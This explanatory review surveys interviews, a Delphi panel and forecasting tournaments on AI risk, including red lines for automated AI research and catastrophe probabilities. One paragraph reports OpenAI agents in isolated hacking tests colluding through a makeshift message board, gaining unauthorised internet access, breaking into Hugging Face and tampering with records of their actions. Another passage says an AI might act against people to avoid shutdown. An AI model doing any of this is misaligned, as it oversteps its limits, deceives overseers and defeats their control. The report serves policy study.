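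The hardest problem with red lines is specifying them. One forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. For example, "AI scores 90% on this test of research skill" is easy to check, but a model could pass the test without being able to improve itself. A red line at "autonomous self-improvement" would describe the actual danger, but nobody knows how to measure it.

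Interviewees also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. A company researcher called verification "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable degree of surveillance.

The remaining objection was that a line could be drawn too early, which would block useful work, or too late to be of use. Another company researcher thought a threshold that seems alarming today might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" if AI reached it.

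A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is partly a defence of them, since a company under commercial pressure can justify ignoring a subtle judgement more easily than breaking a simple rule.

Many interviewees were more comfortable with transparency. They suggested mandatory reports on how much AI research is automated, more outside knowledge of how companies use unreleased models, and meaningful human oversight. One said that monitoring would allow "informed decisions as things develop".

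Reporting avoids most of the timing problem, because a report that turns out to be unnecessary does little harm. But a government still has to define what companies must report, and someone has to check that the reports are true. Reporting also doesn't stop anything by itself. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of automation but have not proposed levels at which those measures would trigger limits.

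Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of limit, a red line for human understanding that would not depend on measuring what an AI system can do. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without AI assistance. If those people could not, work on it would stop until they could. The auditors would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

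### Headline counts that do not match the figures

The study's abstract makes three claims that are stronger than the results reported further on.

| Subject | Abstract | Figures and main text |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe risks | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 called it a serious or primary risk |
| Companies will increasingly keep such models for internal use | 17 of 25 | 10 of the 20 with a clear view |
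| Transparency measures | "almost all" in favour | 5 clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds |

Bodkin and colleagues read the figure of 14 off the study's chart. Fourteen of 25 is 56%, while 20 of 25 is 80%, and Field repeated the larger figure in August 2026. On internal use, six more people gave mixed answers, such as that companies would differ. Adding all six to the ten gives 16, one short of the abstract's 17. The two statements about transparency could both be true, since someone can want both reporting and red lines, but the study gives no count to support "almost all".

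The method may explain some of the mismatch. Field alone developed the categories, and nobody measured how often a second reader would have agreed. An AI model helped to sort the interviews for the charts. The published example of its instructions told it to find relevant passages, quote them and assign each person a position from 0 to 3. Field may have classified some interviews differently from the model, though the study does not report this. Until someone recounts the interviewees' positions from the transcripts, it is safer to conclude only that more than half of them thought the risk serious.

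Like the Warwick interviews, the study probably attracted people unusually interested in its subject. The interviewers also invited some of the policy objections by asking whether safeguards could do "more harm than good" and what could go wrong with a treaty. A programme that trains AI safety researchers funded the study.

### What had happened by December 2026

The interviewees who expected rapid automation were right about the first steps. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

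One company researcher's forecast of AI progress was confident but still too slow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The researcher assumed that this length would double every four months and thought 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away. That implies a starting point of 1.25 hours (40 ÷ 2⁵) and tasks of about six hours by June 2026. Anthropic reports that by then METR had measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

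METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This finding matters more than earlier evidence of faster tools, which do not necessarily lead to faster progress. The assessment drew on eleven weeks of access to company data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Depending on the analysis, the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

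A doubling is a large effect but falls short of an explosion. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the sceptics who expected limited computing power to slow progress soon. The prediction that computing power would matter only at full automation has not yet been tested.

The finding also supports the claim that company researchers had seen a real effect, but their impressions are still a poor measure of its size. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

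Recent results somewhat weaken the sceptics' case on judgement. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models propose a next step. A separate AI judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong. In another project, AI agents designed all their own experiments on a safety problem and far outperformed two human researchers, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

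Anthropic still considers choosing problems and recognising dead ends a human strength. Its co-founder Jack Clark argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the engineering side of AI development is ready for automation, and treats original research ideas as the next question. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem since the interviews, so a general claim that it cannot find deep new ideas is hard to maintain. But a proof can be checked, while the value of a research direction often becomes clear only years later. Ordinary office work is also still difficult for AI. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six leading models met the organisation's standard for an employee.

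Companies have kept models to themselves, though often only temporarily. Interviewees who had expected this cited the advantage over competitors (12 interviews) and the shortage of computing power (10), while others thought the need for revenue would force a release (10). Both pressures seem to have influenced companies, which, as Bodkin and colleagues note, used Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before making them available to others.

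The risk from internal use proved real in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, they instead communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI had not released the model publicly, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered it.

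The interviewees' wish for transparency is partly being met, mostly through voluntary action. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed an open statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to embed outside evaluators permanently. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not cover internal research adequately or do not specify what companies must report.

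Anthropic's risk report shows why outside access matters. In August 2026 the public version stated that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, calling it "plausible" that the company had passed that level. METR could point out the difference only because it had read both versions. Anthropic then removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

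The same episode shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a red line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evaluators could not be certain, even with the company's private data.

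## A panel of 272 experts ranks 24 risks from AI

Most of the researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed thought that automating AI research would amplify other risks from AI. Saeri and colleagues asked a much larger panel to estimate how severe such risks are. Their Delphi study ran from September to November 2025 and came out in June 2026. It covered 24 risks, from biased decisions and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The list comes from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

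### Specialists in AI risk

Panel members needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most were therefore specialists in AI's dangers, unlike the general AI researchers in the AI Impacts and UCL surveys. Universities employed 45% of those who named an employer, and frontier AI companies employed nine (4%). The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe.

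The team invited 826 people from its own database and from participants' suggestions, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so panellists, about 40% of the panel, seem to have come through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more worried than other experts. Panellists also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Researchers often specialise in a danger because they think it matters, which could push the estimates up further.

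Five of the study's 188 authors designed and analysed it, and many of the other 183 were panellists. Authorship may have encouraged people to finish a long questionnaire, and 214 of the 272 panellists completed all three rounds. But panellists who were also authors helped to review the text that interprets their own answers, so the long author list is not an independent endorsement. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two co-authors list the bank as their affiliation. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the analysis, and they have published the data.

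### Three rounds of answers

The panellists rated the risks in September and could revise their ratings in October and November, each time after seeing the previous round's results. The questionnaire came pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

Saeri and colleagues do not report figures for each round, so it is hard to tell how much the exchange of comments changed the answers. Some panellists changed their minds. After reading the comments, one moved schools and universities from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable" to problems caused by interacting AI agents. Others kept their ratings and wrote that the majority had misunderstood the question. At the end, the panel still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

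### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. They first assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
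| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panellists had to rate it at the level of the most severe one, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland. An event that cost $100 billion would therefore count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody.

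The top level includes extinction, but it starts at a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

The financial threshold is lower still. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would reach $100 billion, even in a future where humanity was flourishing. Others spread the $100 billion over five years and argued that cyberattacks or AI-assisted scams already cost more than the resulting $20 billion a year. When these panellists gave a high probability of catastrophe, they were partly describing harm they believed was already happening.

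Another panellist asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it, which the question did not specify. The choice could change the answer a great deal, since criminals who now use AI for scams would have stolen some of the money anyway.

Different kinds of harm at the same level are not equally severe either. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, because they raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test but did not extend the level below it. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions". But the panel's figure also covers purely financial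 disasters, and the study does not show how much of the probability they account for.

### The five most severe risks

These five risks had the highest mean severity on the scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic):

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
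| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. "False information" means errors that AI spreads inadvertently; deliberate propaganda is a separate risk.

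The order within the table means very little because the mean severities are almost identical and all five intervals include a 17.5% chance of catastrophe. The intervals reflect how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but not the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

Two risks can also have the same mean severity but different chances of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that mean severity is the average of the severity levels, numbered 1 to 5, weighted by the points each level received. A risk that is certain to cause severe harm (level 4) scores 4, and so does a risk with equal chances of substantial harm (level 3) and catastrophic harm (level 5).

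This is why AI that pursues its own goals is missing from the table. The panel put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, higher than for false information and about the same as for competitive dynamics. Axios was therefore wrong to report that the five risks stood out for their higher probabilities.

The panellists also each chose up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them, and could include risks outside their specialism. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%. These three risks rank high even when everyone votes, which is some evidence that their specialists did not simply overrate them. Competitive dynamics and false information were not in the top five.

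### Eighteen risks above 10%

The most quoted result is that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a reference level, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. A 5% threshold would have included all 24 risks, and a 20% threshold would have excluded three of the five in the table.

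The figures are also means, so a few very high answers can raise them. One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it could lead to races and unsafe releases.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages are beliefs, not frequencies, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They describe the panel's estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, by which they mean within a factor of ten. Estimates of 2% and 20% would meet that standard, but a policymaker would probably treat those two risks very differently.

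However, some panellists may have underestimated how fast AI would progress. One expected that by 2030 AI could reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and called this forecast conservative. METR's measurements up to June 2026 suggest that AI could do this well before 2030.

### Why the probabilities cannot be added

The chances of the individual risks can't be added to get the chance of any catastrophe. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each would add up to 180%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. One reason the sum fails is that the categories overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Catastrophes may also share a cause, as when a race between companies leads to a careless release that enables a cyberattack.

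The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how much the risks overlap. If the eighteen risks were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If every catastrophe also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, it would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns readers not to calculate one from the separate figures.

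### What mitigations might achieve

Panellists then repeated their estimates, assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, but five still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%, from at most 34 panellists), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

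The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the chance from power centralisation fell by about two fifths. Comments from two panellists suggest a reason for the difference. One thought developers could easily reduce the competition between them. Another argued that concentrated power is hard to reverse because the companies building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

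These comparisons cannot show which policies would work, because the scenario did not specify any. Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario brief to avoid steering the answers, and acknowledge that panellists may have imagined different measures. People who have just given one estimate may also lower it by a round number when told to assume some safeguards. A panellist raised this possibility after noticing that estimates for overreliance on AI had fallen by about five percentage points.

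### Those responsible and those at risk

The panel also rated seven groups for their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it, again from 1 to 5. Companies that develop general-purpose AI had a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) for most risks. AI users and other members of the public mostly had a median of 4 or 5 for vulnerability but no more than about 3 for responsibility. The panel rated companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable. It considered information, finance and national security the most exposed industries.

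Agreement was strongest at the extremes of the scale. For consensus, Saeri and colleagues required 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly (the second figure is 50% in their supplement). Panellists reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. This difference is partly arithmetic, because the median can be 5, the top of the scale, only if about half the panel or more chose 5.

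Some panellists rejected the majority's view of responsibility. One compared AI to a knife and argued that holding the manufacturer responsible for stabbings would lead to blunt knives. Another thought that blaming governance actors for AI-assisted fraud was like blaming judges for crime. A third wrote that chatbot makers should not have to protect call-centre workers, just as solar panel makers should not have to protect coal miners.

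These objections partly come from the definition. The study used a single rating to cover who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose actions contribute to it. A government might score high because it can pass laws, and a developer because its product causes the harm. The panel's answer is still more specific than the UCL survey's finding that two thirds of AI researchers held AI's creators responsible for its effects, because the panel rated developers, the companies that deploy their models, and regulators separately.

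### From ratings to rules

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary of the study, concludes that risks this large need much stronger mitigation, that voluntary action by developers is not enough, and that some risks require international coordination or wider reforms, such as competition policy and protections for workers.

The argument against relying on voluntary action is that a company slowing down to make its models safer bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Saeri and colleagues propose changing this incentive through regulation, liability, compulsory insurance or transparency requirements. They also worry that companies and governments could fail together, because companies under competitive pressure may lobby for weaker rules.

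The summary overstates what the panel decided by attributing the three conclusions to the experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask the panel which measures would work, which ones governments should adopt or what they would cost. They drew the conclusions themselves, although many panellists put their names to the paper.

The conclusion about the size of the risks depends most on the panel's percentages. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite safety guidelines for American dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and study past failures, whereas the panel gave opinions on a scale that treats a financial loss like a million deaths. The economic argument depends less on these figures, because even if the true risks were a tenth as large, a developer would still bear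 the cost of precautions that mainly protect other people.

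## Forecasts of catastrophe by experts and superforecasters

Participants in forecasting tournaments have estimated a far lower chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 than Saeri and colleagues' panel did. The main tournament is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-range forecasters hold distinctive views about the distant future.

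The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These two numbers are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI.

### How the tournament worked

Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised both their numbers and their written explanations. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. It can score forecasts for dates up to 2030 against what happens, but for later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for accurately predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. This encourages careful thought if careful people tend towards the truth, but it also rewards anyone who can predict the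 others' mistakes.

A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the median probabilities for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
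| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Only 29 AI experts answered, so the ratio is imprecise. Grace and colleagues cite 95% intervals of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks also gave a higher median than the superforecasters, at 2%.

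Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe but less likely to kill everyone:

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because funders worried about information hazards. The superforecasters' five extinction figures add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians from separate questions need not add up, but superforecasters may also have allowed for dangers that were not on the list. Across all fields, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, according to the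 Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

### Why months of argument changed few minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. Few people changed their minds even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

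In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format. They argued in written threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and as a result many discussions lost people who might have changed their course.

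About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is influenced their answers, and an argument about AI alone would not change that sense.

The most and least worried participants largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-range indicators, so few of the results could soon show which group was right.

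Sceptical and worried participants also disagreed about how AI could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down, and that humans would defend themselves. Worried participants listed possible methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and argued that AI might only need to succeed once. They thought a system might act against people to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that humans need to survive.

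A survey after the tournament separated this dispute from the one about timing. Participants had to assume that AGI, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change, arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from an earlier 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of their disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. Superforecasters seem to have doubted that AI could cause extinction quickly more than they doubted that it could do so at all.

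Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates. In the top fifth, the median probability given to extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, of whom there were only five. This would favour the low estimates if people with high reciprocal scores also make more accurate long-range forecasts, which nobody has yet shown. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasting for years, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

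The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share only once, in the later survey, when they were asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nothing was being spent on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI safety was underfunded at its current budget. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely can therefore still favour spending more to prevent it.

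### Who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that this design lets researchers see which experts revise their views in response to new evidence, whereas separate surveys may differ only because different people replied.

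Many of the experts are not AI researchers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| AI policy specialists | 119 |
| Computer scientists | 76 |
| AI industry staff | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |

Policy specialists and economists together make up 55% of the experts. The published figures weight the four groups equally, so a panel median reflects computer scientists' views no more than economists'. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

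About 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the recruitment lists (7%) took part, and others joined after people already invited recommended them. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences and found that their main results hardly changed. They also found no systematic differences between the four groups of experts. But both checks used questions about AI's progress and adoption, so they do not show that the groups agree about catastrophe.

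The project pays experts $2,000 a year for full participation, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each early survey, nearly three times as long as respondents spent on the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Open Philanthropy helps fund the project and also supported AI Impacts.

### Catastrophe if AI progress is slow or rapid

The panel's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It kept the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, but forecasters had to assume a particular pace of AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI:

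| Pace of progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the increase is more than twelvefold (1 ÷ 0.08). The later ratio may be smaller because AI progress that is slow until 2030 could still catch up in the following seventy years, which the 2% includes.

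The fivefold figure appears to be the ratio of two medians, and a typical forecaster's own two estimates may differ by more or less than that. Suppose three forecasters give 1%, 2% and 8% for slow progress and, in the same order, 10%, 4% and 16% for rapid progress. The median rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, but two of the three forecasters only doubled their estimates.

Forecasters on both sides of the argument agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected a smaller disaster to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

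Assuming rapid progress, the experts' median forecast was a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

The experts seem to think that rapid progress would add danger from AI without much changing the danger from other sources. In the rapid case, subtracting the 10% for AI from the 15% total leaves about 5% for everything else. In the slow case, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which again leaves nearly 5%.

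The two-thirds share also depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming a factor in every kind of catastrophe, while those who gave it a small share treated the other dangers as separate. If a faulty AI warning system led to a nuclear war, the first group might count it as an AI catastrophe and the second as a nuclear one.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030, with catastrophe defined as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. This rough comparison suggests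 that specialists in AI risk are more worried than the broader panel even about events of similar size.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Combining the figures for slow and rapid progress into one overall estimate requires knowing how likely each pace is. The panel's first survey seemed to provide this. According to the original report, the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

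Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the survey asked experts to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The experts were therefore forecasting a vote, not estimating the probability of each scenario. Similarly, a pollster might predict that a candidate will win 55% of the vote without thinking that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

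In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal gives an example of how far an expert's probability of rapid progress can be from the vote share they predict for it. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. The expert's best prediction of the vote share is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. With the same assumptions, an expert who predicts a 23% vote share believes rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

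Nobody can correct the published figure this way, because nobody knows how each expert interpreted the question. The question came with more than three pages of scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering it as a probability question.

The institute corrected the report by early December 2025. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question, saying it can score a predicted vote in 2030 even if people still disagree then about how fast progress has been. It also argued that the report's main findings rest on other evidence. titotal accepts that the error affects only one of 18 questions, but would also have asked the experts for their own probabilities. Asking for both seems right, since readers mainly want to know what the experts believe.

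Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, which might have pushed answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but AI has since gone beyond that in mathematics.

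### Will a government restrict a release?

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The panel was forecasting what governments will do, which may differ from what its members want.

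Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to European Union powers due to take effect in August 2026 and to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later restriction thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release.

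On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released both models. A strict definition makes a forecast easy to score, but here it excluded a forceful government action close to what the forecasters had in mind.

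### Forecasts that AI overtook

By September 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Participants had badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
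| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In 2022, experts expected AI to win the Olympiad gold medal in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

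On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, though superforecasters did so by less. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

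Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

The newer panel made the same mistake about AI. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. The jump was partly due to the test having only fifteen problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader pointed out that the four leading models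 before it had each solved only one but had solved three between them.

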